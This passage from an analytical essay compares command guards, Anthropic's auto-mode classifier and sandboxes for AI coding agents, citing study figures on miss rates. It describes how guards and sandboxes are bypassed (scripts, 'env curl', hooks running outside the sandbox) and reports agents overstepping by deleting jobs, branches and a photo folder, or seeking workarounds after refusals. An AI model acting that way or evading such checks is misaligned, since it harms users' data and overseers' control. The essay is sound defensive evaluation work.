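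When the company also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. In the chosen version, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot distinguish a name the agent found in a search from one it made up.

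The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. Asking "Can we fix this?" does not authorise a fix, and a request to clean up old branches does not authorise a mass deletion on the remote server, since the user may have meant only the local ones. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block this because the job might belong to someone else. A list of dangerous commands would not catch the mistake, since cancelling a job is an ordinary action.

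The classifier can also handle some cases that dcg cannot detect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the script's text is part of an earlier tool call, and the classifier is supposed to judge what the script does. A script that was already in the project is harder, because its contents would reach the agent as a tool result. Anthropic has since given the classifier some information from outside the conversation. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, the classifier is now told which files have uncommitted changes, so it can treat the command as harmless in a clean folder and dangerous in one with uncommitted changes. dcg blocks the command in both.

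After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness brings in a person. If the agent is running unattended, the harness ends the session instead. In one of Anthropic's examples, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the harness prompted the user to decide what to do.

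Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. The announcement's headline and user instructions also list the Ultra plan. Users who had set a different default kept it. Auto mode remained optional for Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude Code through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider, although Anthropic planned to make it the default for them too. On 22 October, Anthropic added that most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would also default to auto mode the following week.

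The announcement cites productivity as well as safety as a reason to use auto mode. Among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted it, users complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. These customers chose to adopt auto mode, so they may already have been heavier users. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its first tests support this, since the classifier missed 17 per cent of a small set of real overeager actions.

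### The dispute on Hacker News

In December 2025, programmers on the discussion site Hacker News argued about whether guards are worth having at all. They were discussing kenryu's post about the plugin CC Safety Net, *A Claude Code plugin that catch destructive Git and filesystem commands*. The commenter TheDong called the plugin "a solution at the wrong layer". A computer offers so many ways to achieve the same effect that no list of bad commands can be complete, and coding agents are good at finding another way when one fails. TheDong preferred to run the agent in a container holding only the code, and to keep sending commits out of it so that the agent could not delete the project's history. Another commenter said that setting up a container took about five minutes.

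TheDong is right that the list can never be complete. Emanuel accepts this about dcg, and kenryu says CC Safety Net is easier to bypass than a sandbox because it only analyses the text of commands. But a guard can still block the commands on its list, and if agents' most common destructive mistakes involve a handful of Git and deletion commands, that could prevent much of the loss. How much depends on how often agents make these mistakes rather than others, and nobody in the thread had figures for that. One commenter had produced more than 150,000 lines of code with AI and never seen a destructive command, while another had lost local changes on the day they commented, when Claude ran `git restore` against explicit instructions.

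The container is also more complicated than it sounds. Sending commits elsewhere, as TheDong advises, saves only committed work. The five-minute estimate may be right for a small project, but not for the more complex set-ups Scott Logic described.

kenryu replied in the plugin's documentation, not in the thread, that a sandbox will still let an agent discard uncommitted changes, clear stashed work or overwrite a remote branch on a permitted host. kenryu also names the cases where a sandbox is the better choice, which include prompt injection, malicious software packages, untrusted code and control of the network. Most of the disagreement therefore concerns different dangers. TheDong was thinking of an agent that keeps pursuing a goal after a refusal, and kenryu of one that makes a mistake and can be corrected.

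How an agent reacts to a blocked command may depend partly on how the guard refuses it. TheDong feared that blocking a command would push the agent into stranger and riskier attempts. A commenter called SOLAR_FIELDS, who had experimented with hooks for months, had seen agents loop or try things at random when a hook blocked them without explaining what to do. SOLAR_FIELDS found that short, specific messages worked much better, but that too many at once led the agent to look for workarounds. Another commenter, roywiggins, suggested stopping the agent at the first dangerous attempt and waiting for the user, so that it never gets a second try. That would remove much of the danger TheDong described, but it would bring back some of the interruptions that guards are meant to avoid.

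## The case for using both

The commenters who argued over kenryu's plugin were mostly worried about different dangers, and anyone worried about both has a reason to use both methods. A sandbox limits what a command can reach but allows foolish actions within those limits. A guard checks the action itself, but if it wrongly allows one, nothing limits the damage. If the two fail on different actions, each can stop harm that the other would allow.

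### Five failures under four set-ups

We can check this against the developer's laptop. Suppose the guard is dcg with its PostgreSQL rules turned on, and the sandbox is Claude Code's command sandbox around the real workspace. The developer has tightened the sandbox so that commands cannot read the stored keys, contact unlisted hosts or be retried outside it. The agent acts only through shell commands. We inferred the results below from the tools' documentation, not from a trial.

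| What the agent does | Neither | Guard only | Sandbox only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes the project folder | Harm | No harm if dcg recognises the command | Harm | No harm if dcg recognises the command |
| Deletes files outside the workspace | Harm | No harm if dcg recognises the command | No harm | No harm |
| Discards the day's uncommitted edits | Harm | No harm if dcg recognises the command | Harm | No harm if dcg recognises the command |
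| Sends a key to a stranger | Harm | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| Drops a table in the live database | Harm | No harm if dcg recognises the command | No harm without the credential, harm with it | No harm without the credential; with it, no harm if dcg recognises the command |

The sandbox does not prevent a mistaken deletion inside the workspace, because the agent needs to write there to do its job and the operating system treats deleting the source code as one more write. Vaughan's *Destructive Command Defence in Depth* notes that OpenAI's Codex sandbox also permits `rm -rf src/`. `git reset --hard` gets through for the same reason. dcg blocks both commands if the agent types them directly, so adding it to the sandbox saves the day's code. But if the agent runs a clean-up script that contains the deletion, dcg checks only the script's name, and the developer loses the code under all four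 set-ups.

The sandbox protects files outside the workspace more firmly. dcg would block a plain `rm -rf` on a test folder full of links, but a developer who thought the folder was disposable might approve the command anyway. Under the sandbox, the operating system would still block deletion of anything outside the permitted folders. However, the developer who lost files through junctions was using Windows, where Claude Code's sandbox runs only inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment.

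dcg has no basic rule against sending a key to a stranger. The tightened sandbox blocks both the reading of the file and the upload, so here the guard adds little.

Unless the developer passes the live database's credential into the sandbox, the agent cannot log in to drop the table. If the developer supplies the credential and allows the database's host so that the agent can make a repair, the sandbox permits `DROP TABLE` just as it permits a harmless query, and only dcg can block the command. A weaker credential can help where the task allows it. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can change live data, but a repair requires write access.

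### Before a command runs, and while it runs

Claude Code's documentation describes permission rules and the sandbox as complementary layers. The rules, and in auto mode the classifier, decide whether the agent may try a command, based mainly on its text. With the sandbox, the operating system then limits what the running process can do. Anthropic says this limit holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". A developer might permanently allow `npm test`, and an attacker might later hide code in one of the tests to look for cloud keys. The rule would still allow the command, but a sandbox that hides the keys would stop the code from reading them.

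The layers also cover different tools. Permission rules apply to every tool, including the file tools and MCP servers that the command sandbox leaves out. One permission rule can protect a key file from both the file-reading tool and shell commands such as `cat`, because Claude Code adds the paths in file rules to the sandbox's limits. But if the developer blocks the file only in the sandbox's settings, the file-reading tool can still open it.

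Turning on the sandbox can also remove a check. In auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands run without a prompt, even if they change files that the agent's editing tool would need approval to change. A developer who used to see a prompt for `git reset --hard` may therefore no longer see one. Claude Code has another mode that keeps the usual prompts for sandboxed commands, but this brings back the interruptions. A better compromise is to use auto-allow mode with a hook such as dcg or a few rules that forbid specific commands. Routine work then runs without interruption, and the hook or rules still check the commands most likely to destroy uncommitted code.

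Codex also combines the two methods. According to Vaughan, its sandbox limits writes to the workspace and turns off network access by default, and a built-in check requires approval for commands such as `rm -rf`, `git reset --hard` and `sudo`. OpenAI extended the check in July 2026 to cover more forms of forced deletion. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't think the sandbox protects the workspace well enough by itself.

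Anthropic takes a similar view of auto mode, calling its classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary" and saying that isolation adds protection when an agent runs unattended. It doesn't say that every auto mode session needs a sandbox, as it does for sessions that skip permission prompts altogether, where little besides the isolation boundary protects the machine. It also warns that the command sandbox alone is not enough for fully unattended work. The classifier is therefore useful inside a sandbox and can work without one, but it can't replace one.

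In *dcg (Destructive Command Guard)*, Emanuel describes the hook as "one layer of protection" alongside the commits, backups and reviews he recommends. He doesn't list a sandbox, and most of the other layers help people recover from mistakes rather than prevent them. Those layers fit dcg's purpose, because a copy on another server protects code even when dcg misses the command that deletes it.

### Apache Magpie's arrangement

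Apache Magpie, a framework from the Apache Software Foundation, shows how sandboxing and in-place guardrails can serve different purposes in one system. Open-source maintainers use it to run agents on tasks such as handling security reports. These reports may describe vulnerabilities that the project hasn't announced. Strangers can submit reports, so the agent reads untrusted text on a computer that holds the maintainer's keys.

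*RFC-AI-0002* (Potiuk, 2026) proposes an optional layered set-up for projects, and Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes the layers. A wrapper removes credentials from the environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit from the shell that starts them. A sandbox hides most of the maintainer's home folder from shell commands and limits the hosts they can contact. Permission rules keep the agent's own file tools from accessing credentials, and a person must confirm actions visible to others, such as pushing code.

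Magpie also has a hook called agent-guard, which catches mistakes that the sandbox cannot. The set-up has to let the agent reach GitHub to post comments, but the wording of a comment can do harm. It might notify four maintainers who didn't ask to be involved, or reveal a CVE identifier, the public label for a vulnerability, before the agreed date. According to Apache Magpie, agent-guard reads the exact command, refuses it and tells the model how to correct it, for example by putting a person's login in backticks to avoid notifying them. It responds the same way to an honest mistake and a planted instruction, because both produce the same command.

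Apache Magpie runs `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, outside the sandbox because `gh` needs the maintainer's stored login, which the sandbox hides. Magpie relies on guards to control it instead. One rule forbids the command that prints the login token, and others prompt a person to confirm changes. agent-guard checks `gh` and `git` commands, along with a few other programs that can run outside the sandbox. The sandbox stops commands from reading SSH keys, which agent-guard does not do, as Magpie acknowledges in its threat model. Magpie argues for this arrangement from its design, without comparing incidents.

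### When the layers miss the same things

Two layers can look stronger on paper than they are. The share of dangerous actions that gets past both is

share the guard misses × share of those misses that the sandbox permits.

Suppose a guard misses 20 per cent of dangerous actions and a sandbox permits 30 per cent of them. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, 6 per cent of dangerous actions get past both. That share rises to 20 per cent, the same as with the guard alone, if the sandbox permits everything the guard misses, and falls to zero if it blocks everything the guard misses. These figures are invented, but they show that how much the failures overlap matters as much as the quality of each layer.

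On the developer's laptop, dcg and the sandbox have fairly different weaknesses. The sandbox always permits `git reset --hard`, which dcg always recognises in its plain form. But both allow a script to delete uncommitted code in the workspace. Neither stops a table from being dropped through an MCP server, because both cover only shell commands. A second rule guard would help little with the script, because it would also work mainly from the command's text. An off-site backup would protect the code from the script, and a permission rule could forbid the MCP server's deletion tool.

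Vaughan recommends using only one guard hook because a second adds delay and catches little more. The delay is a weak reason, since dcg usually takes microseconds. Overlap is a better reason, but the amount of overlap depends on the guards. dcg's basic rules and kenryu's newer version cover many of the same deletions, but only kenryu's version covers access to keys.

The objection about shared weaknesses is strongest when an allowed host accepts uploads. Magpie lets sandboxed commands contact GitHub, where an attacker could have an account. Its rules also forbid `curl`, a common program for sending data. Apache Magpie calls these rules advisory because an agent can get around them by typing `env curl` or making the request from a Python script. Magpie relies on its list of allowed hosts to stop such requests, but the list doesn't stop uploads to GitHub, so in that case the second layer is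 mostly useful against carelessness.

### The upkeep of two layers

Combining the methods can more than double the work, because each exception to one creates work for the other. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* gives many examples. In one, Magpie runs `gh` outside the sandbox, so it needs rules for the dangerous `gh` commands. A single rule to confirm every `gh` command would be simpler, but in Claude Code a rule that asks for confirmation overrides one that allows a command, so even viewing a pull request would trigger a prompt. Magpie therefore lists each `gh` command that changes something, and somebody has to update the list when GitHub adds another.

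Some agents also work in the background, where they can't show a prompt, so Claude Code silently denies any action that needs one. A report that covers dozens of security issues may then be incomplete, with no explanation. To prevent this, Magpie requires that its tool for reading GitHub data never trigger a prompt.

A guard can weaken the sandbox. A hook runs outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions, so an agent that can change the hook's code can escape. Magpie runs some of its tools through `uv`, a program that manages Python software. Sandboxed commands used to share a storage folder with the copy of `uv` that ran outside the sandbox, so a command could have planted code there that an outside tool would later run. Magpie now uses separate folders inside and outside the sandbox.

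Most developers won't face this much work. Magpie's agents use email, GitHub and several private systems, and the sandbox needs an exception for each one. An agent that uses only a project folder and a package registry needs far fewer exceptions. On a Mac, its user can turn on Claude Code's sandbox without installing anything, and dcg installs with one command. The upkeep becomes a serious objection when the agent needs many services that the sandbox would otherwise block.

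### False confidence

People may also take less care with each layer because they trust the other. Apache Magpie's threat model has a "false friend" column for features that users might mistake for stronger protection. It describes agent-guard there as "a policy check, not containment". This warning from the designers doesn't measure how often people make the mistake.

The danger is greatest when a layer can stop working while the agent continues, as can happen with both Claude Code's sandbox and dcg. A developer who approved a broad set of commands because the sandbox would contain them could then have neither protection. Magpie displays the sandbox's state throughout the session and shows a banner for each request to run a command outside it. Claude Code can also refuse to start without the sandbox, which is safer than relying on someone to notice a warning.

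### Environments that can be thrown away

A guard adds little protection in an environment that the user can delete and rebuild. If an agent works on a copy of a public project, with no credentials and no network connection, the user loses only the time it takes to start again after a wrong deletion. Anthropic says that a tight boundary lets people relax their oversight, and that seems right in this case, because a guard would mainly block safe actions by mistake.

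The case for leaving out the guard weakens once the environment holds something the user wants to keep. Even a temporary copy may contain six hours of code that exists nowhere else. If the agent also has a credential that can overwrite a shared branch, deleting the environment won't undo any damage to that branch.

Git worktrees are easy to misjudge for this reason. A worktree is an extra working folder connected to the same project history, and developers often give one to an agent so that it doesn't disturb their own files. Vaughan suggests looser rules for agents in worktrees, because the main branch is untouched if the agent discards its edits. But according to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox also lets an agent in a linked worktree write to most of the history folder that all the worktrees share. The agent needs this access to make commits, but could also use it to delete other branches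 or stashed changes. Giving the agent a separate copy of the repository would protect them.

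## How much guards miss

A guard's value depends on how often it misses dangerous actions and on who would check them otherwise. Most users of coding agents used to answer permission prompts themselves, so human review is the natural baseline.

### How well people check

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97 per cent and suggested that many people approve prompts by reflex.

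A high approval rate doesn't prove that users miss dangerous commands. If only one prompt in 100 concerned a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99 per cent of prompts. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude shows them but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action, which is stronger evidence. But the comparison is loose, because a plan offers more to disagree with and people reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger.

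According to Anthropic, experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to watch its general direction rather than each step. That may catch an agent that goes wrong slowly, but not one that deletes a database in seconds with a single request, as happened at PocketOS.

To test people's vigilance more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

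The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed level.

Auto mode also blocked nearly every command that testers blocked. It allowed only 6 of those commands, while testers approved 800 that auto mode blocked. Using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, and 110 would still have got past both. A person who has already clicked through dozens of prompts therefore adds very little protection beyond what a classifier provides, at least for commands like these.

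The study's testers knew they were being assessed, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. But they were working in a test environment rather than in their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command and may have been less careful. The study can't separate these opposing effects. The commands were also obviously dangerous, and a classifier should handle those better than commands whose danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions.

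Despite these results, some people review high-stakes changes themselves, as Anthropic advises. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure so that he can verify each tool call by hand. This is reasonable if a person checking a few calls on a system they know does much better than a tester on their fiftieth prompt. That seems likely, but no one has published a measurement, and even the testers' early rate of 17 per cent was poor.

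Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is better evidence than the tester study in one respect, because the users were doing their own work. But they weren't assigned to a mode at random, and people who approve actions manually may do so because their work is riskier.

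### What auto mode misses

Before releasing auto mode, Anthropic tested it on three sets of actions, first with the fast filter alone and then with the slower review added.

| Test set | What the test measures | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
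| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower review cuts false blocks on the real tool calls from about 850 to about 40, but it also misses more harmful actions. Anthropic could have shipped a guard that missed far fewer of the 52 overeager actions, but it would have interrupted harmless work about 20 times as often. The 17 per cent miss rate therefore reflects a choice to interrupt users less, as well as the limits of the model.

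In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might respond by overwriting the branch's history. The classifier identified this as destructive but treated the request as permission. It also sometimes treated approval of an earlier action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

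At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 25 tool calls has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false block, if each call carries that risk independently. Vorwerck reports that roughly 10 per cent of one Gusto team's sessions included a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false blocks alone could produce the same figure. Gusto would need to sort the refusals into right and wrong ones before the figure could support that claim, although one of its engineers says the refusals he saw made sense.

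### How little 52 cases can establish

Seventeen per cent of 52 is about 9 missed actions. If the 52 cases were a random sample, the usual estimate of the error would be

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.17 × 0.83 / 52) ≈ 0.05.

Two standard errors either side of the estimate give a range of roughly 7 to 27 per cent. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, gives about 9 to 30 per cent. The data are therefore consistent with a guard that misses anywhere from one dangerous action in 11 to nearly one in 3.

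The cases weren't a random sample either. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes harm that nobody noticed, and a classifier might well miss the same subtle cases. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on this test set, which tends to make results look better than they would be on new cases, and confidence intervals don't account for the selection or the tuning.

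The sample of 1,000 synthetic leaks is large enough to put the miss rate between about 4 and 7 per cent, but that estimate covers only the kinds of leak that Anthropic thought to generate. These include uploads of sensitive data and credentials hidden in web addresses, many of them disguised.

### A much harder test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the first independent evaluation of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. They wrote 128 prompts that asked an agent to delete old branches, cancel cluster jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things they might cover and how much a mistake would matter.

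For each prompt, a fixed rule determined what the agent was allowed to touch. For example, if the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", it could cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but had to leave `job-dev-4819-x` alone. The researchers ran each prompt once in a container with simulated command-line tools, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. They then recorded whether auto mode had allowed or blocked each of the 253 actions that changed something.

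| Actions | Dangerous | Missed | Harmless | Blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 69 | 22 |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 42 | 0 |
| All | 142 | 115 | 111 | 22 |

Auto mode's classifier missed 81 per cent of the dangerous actions and blocked about 20 per cent of the harmless ones. Its false-block rate rose from 9 per cent where a mistake would do little damage to 35 per cent where it would do more, yet it still missed about three-quarters of the dangerous actions in the high-stakes cases. Ji and colleagues note that the agent often retried blocked commands one at a time, which inflated the count of false blocks.

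On the same prompts with no guard, the agent completed 29.7 per cent of the tasks safely, compared with 32.8 per cent under auto mode. The difference is 4 tasks out of 128, and with one run per prompt it could easily be chance.

A language model, Claude Opus, judged whether each action stayed within the permitted targets. A person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 44. According to Ji and colleagues, reversing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6 per cent, so labelling errors probably don't explain the result.

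### How 17 and 81 per cent can both be right

Part of the gap comes from edits to project files, which the classifier never reviews. In the simulation, files such as `jobs.json` held the cluster's state. When the agent couldn't find the normal command for cancelling a job, it sometimes deleted the job's entry from the file, which counted as cancelling it.

On a real cluster, editing a local file would usually cancel nothing, so those 51 misses are weak evidence about most projects. They matter more for projects whose files control live infrastructure. Ji and colleagues give the example of infrastructure-as-code, in which tools build servers and networks from descriptions stored in the project. Even there, a live system normally changes only when something applies the edited file, so a guard or a person may get another chance to block the change.

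Leaving out the file edits reduces the miss rate from 81 to 70 per cent, which is still about four times Anthropic's figure. The tasks account for much of the remaining gap. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side under similar names, so the agent could easily choose the wrong one. To catch the mistake, the classifier would need information about which job belonged to whom. That information appears in the output of the agent's tools, which the classifier doesn't receive. Withholding this output helps against attackers but makes this kind of mistake harder to detect.

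The two studies also label dangerous actions differently. In Anthropic's set, an action counted as dangerous because a person had noticed it and objected. In the other study, any action outside the permitted targets counted, even cancelling a minor job in a development queue. Some of those actions would probably never have drawn a complaint in real use.

Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic's figure is the better guide to the mistakes its employees notice in ordinary coding. Ji and colleagues' result is more relevant to a vague request to tidy up a shared system, where neighbouring items belong to other people. Neither is a general miss rate for the classifier.

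Other guards' results vary just as widely between tests. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven guards on four benchmarks. A guard called TRACES caught 96.3 per cent of the dangerous runs on the benchmark that had also supplied the training data, but only 16.2 per cent on another. The paper's own guard was steadier, catching between 74 and 96 per cent, but its false-block rate ranged from under 4 per cent to over 29 per cent.

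### When someone is trying to get through

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given.

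Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent with no guard, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a real attacker could adapt them to the current one.

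In the same test, 19 per cent of attacks on OpenAI's Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded when Codex had full access. The rate was 5.8 per cent in its Auto-review mode, where a second model reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. Auto-review mode thus stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, though the sandbox may account for some of that reduction. Anthropic paid for this comparison with a competitor, and OpenAI has since changed Auto-review.

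Willison said he would love to believe the result for Claude but wanted more independent confirmation. On 26 August, the security researcher Rehberger published attacks on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in three or four runs out of five, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Five runs are far too few to estimate the success rate, but even one success shows that it isn't zero.

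Rule guards also have trouble with disguised commands. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, reports that most published lists of forbidden commands are fragile.

### A stricter design and its price

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a stricter arrangement borrowed from accounting, where the person who requests a payment shouldn't also approve it. One component drafts an action, a gate with fixed rules decides on it, another component carries it out, and an auditor reviews the records. Each approval works once and covers only the exact contents of the file the gate examined, so the agent can't get a harmless script approved, then replace it.

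Jing built 313 test cases, including 117 working attempts to disguise a forbidden action, for example by writing a protected path in an unusual form. With no protection, 98.3 per cent of these attempts succeeded. A gate that searched the command's text reduced this to 43.6 per cent, and the full set of checks reduced it to 30.8 per cent. An operating-system sandbox then cut it to 7.7 per cent.

However, the complete system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1 per cent. All six refusals came from the sandbox, which blocked work in temporary folders that the gate allowed. Better settings might prevent some of these refusals. With only 54 tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 22 per cent.

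The drop from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent is therefore weaker evidence for strict guards than it first appears. The gate and its approval checks still let through nearly a third of the disguised attacks, and the sandbox stopped three-quarters of those. Jing also counted every request for human approval as granted. That assumption makes for a strict test of the gate, but it is plausible given how Anthropic's testers behaved. It may also make the gate look more convenient than it is, because needless prompts did not count as refusals.

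Jing worked alone and tested his own design on his own benchmark, and the paper is awaiting publication. The main results also rely on a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, 7.6 per cent had an effect, but the outcomes of individual attacks often differed from the model's predictions.

Jing also tested three language models without any gate, telling them to require approval before dangerous operations and asking them to rule on the cases. Together they permitted 78 per cent of the dangerous ones. When asked about the same case five times, they gave the same answer every time in only 49 to 71 per cent of cases.

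### Why a small miss rate grows

A miss rate describes one attempt, but an agent may make many. If a guard misses a share m of dangerous actions, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − m)^k.

At auto mode's 17 per cent miss rate, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61 per cent. This figure is uncertain because the miss rate comes from only 52 cases. A miss rate of 9 per cent would give about 38 per cent, and one of 30 per cent would give about 83 per cent.

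The calculation fits five unrelated mistakes spread over weeks of work better than it fits an agent that keeps trying the same thing. Auto mode brings in a person after three refusals in a row, so an agent that only repeats a dangerous action gets three attempts instead of five, and the risk falls to about 43 per cent. The attempts may not be independent either. If the classifier correctly determines that the user never agreed to a deletion, it may block every version of it. But if each refusal helps the agent find a version that looks more acceptable, the risk could be higher than the calculated figure.

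The number of attempts matters as much as the miss rate, and it depends partly on the user. Rashidi cites a benchmark in which Claude Code took unrequested actions in 17.1 per cent of runs when the prompt did not say what the agent was authorised to do. When the prompt did say so, the rate was zero. The 17.1 per cent figure is unrelated to auto mode's 17 per cent, which measures how often a guard missed an agent overstepping. Stating a task's limits in the prompt takes seconds and may prevent more harm than a somewhat better classifier would, though one benchmark is weak evidence for this.

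### What would settle the matter

Nobody has published the data needed to measure a guard's miss rate reliably, which would be a large sample of dangerous actions that agents attempted in real work, collected and labelled by someone with no stake in the guard.

Dangerous actions are rare in real traffic, and records of that traffic are private. OpenAI measured the convenience of Auto-review on its own employees' traffic, where the reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of requests to act outside the sandbox. It used partly synthetic cases to measure safety, because the real traffic contained too few dangerous ones. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a set of 2,643 tool calls, all synthetic because the users' own calls were private.

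Synthetic cases can still measure false blocks well. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) pairs each dangerous task with a harmless twin that has the same files, request and command, and changes only the code the command runs. Blocking the twin is clearly a mistake, so a guard can't score well by refusing everything that looks suspicious.

For real cases, the labellers would need to see the user's request and the state of the files, but not the guard's decision. They would also need to search ordinary sessions, because a sample drawn from complaints leaves out harm that nobody noticed. To measure a miss rate near 17 per cent to within 3 percentage points, they would need about 600 dangerous actions. If one tool call in 1,000 were dangerous, which is only a guess, they would have to examine about 600,000 calls. Few outsiders could obtain that much data, but Anthropic already analyses sessions from accounts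 that have agreed to it, and could perhaps ask those users to let independent researchers do the same.

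## What sandboxes let through

In the 39 papers Rashidi surveyed, researchers almost never compared isolation and access controls on a shared benchmark. Most of the evidence on what gets past a sandbox therefore comes from incidents and from limitations vendors admit to. Incidents are enough to establish that a failure happens, but not to estimate how often.

A sandboxed agent can still cause harm in four ways. It can damage whatever the user put inside the sandbox, or misuse access that the user deliberately gave it. Some of its tools may run outside the sandbox, and the sandbox itself may have a flaw or be misconfigured.

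### Damage to what is inside

In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. According to the AI Incident Database, he alleged that it instead deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family photos. According to the agent's explanation, which Futurism quoted from Davidov's screenshot, a script had run `rm -rf` on the existing photo folder, which the agent had taken to be a separate, empty one. Davidov later said that Apple support helped him recover the files through iCloud.

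The story rests on one user's account. If it is accurate, the photos were presumably in a folder that the agent had permission to change, so they could have disappeared even if Cowork's virtual machine worked correctly.

A sandbox usually accesses the user's files through a mount, which makes a host folder appear inside the sandbox. Cowork has three mount modes, and each would have handled that deletion differently.

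In a read-only folder, the agent can open files but can't change, add or remove any, so the deletion would have failed. Read-only access suits material the agent only needs to consult, such as a year of invoices or a shared code library. The agent has to save its results somewhere else. In Docker Sandboxes, the product in the University of Cambridge trial, users can make an extra folder read-only by adding `:ro` after its name. Read-only access doesn't keep the contents private, since the agent can still read them and may be able to send them out.

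A read-write folder, the usual choice for a coding project, gives no protection against deletion.

The third mode, read-write-no-delete, lets the agent create and change files but not remove them. It would have blocked `rm -rf`, but it wouldn't necessarily save a photo that the agent overwrote. It also suits office documents better than code, because Git often removes the old copy of a file before writing the new one. Anthropic notes that commands such as `git checkout` fail with the error "unable to unlink old" when Claude Code's sandbox protects a file they need to replace. A no-delete folder would probably cause similar errors in ordinary development.

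Cowork now also asks before it permanently deletes files, which amounts to a guardrail inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that this protection does not cover computer use, in which Claude clicks and types in the user's apps. Through those apps, Claude can also delete files outside the folders the user has connected.

An agent running on a remote machine can still act on the user's files. Since 6 October 2026, new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run in temporary environments on Anthropic's servers. These environments can't reach the user's home or company network, but the agent can still work in connected folders through the desktop app. Anthropic says that isolation limits where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude reads or does.

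Giving the agent a copy protects the original, but the results it sends back can still cause harm. The Cambridge team tells its engineers to review an agent's changes before merging them, because isolation doesn't ensure that the new code is safe. Some files can do damage before anyone merges them. Anthropic warns that a session in its separate sandbox runtime may be able to write to places where Claude Code looks for its configuration. A hook planted there would run outside the sandbox the next time the user started Claude Code normally. The runtime blocks the riskiest of these paths, but on Linux it lists them only at launch, so it doesn't cover a repository that the agent creates later. Anthropic advises users to check the writable folders after an unattended run.

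### Leaving by an approved route

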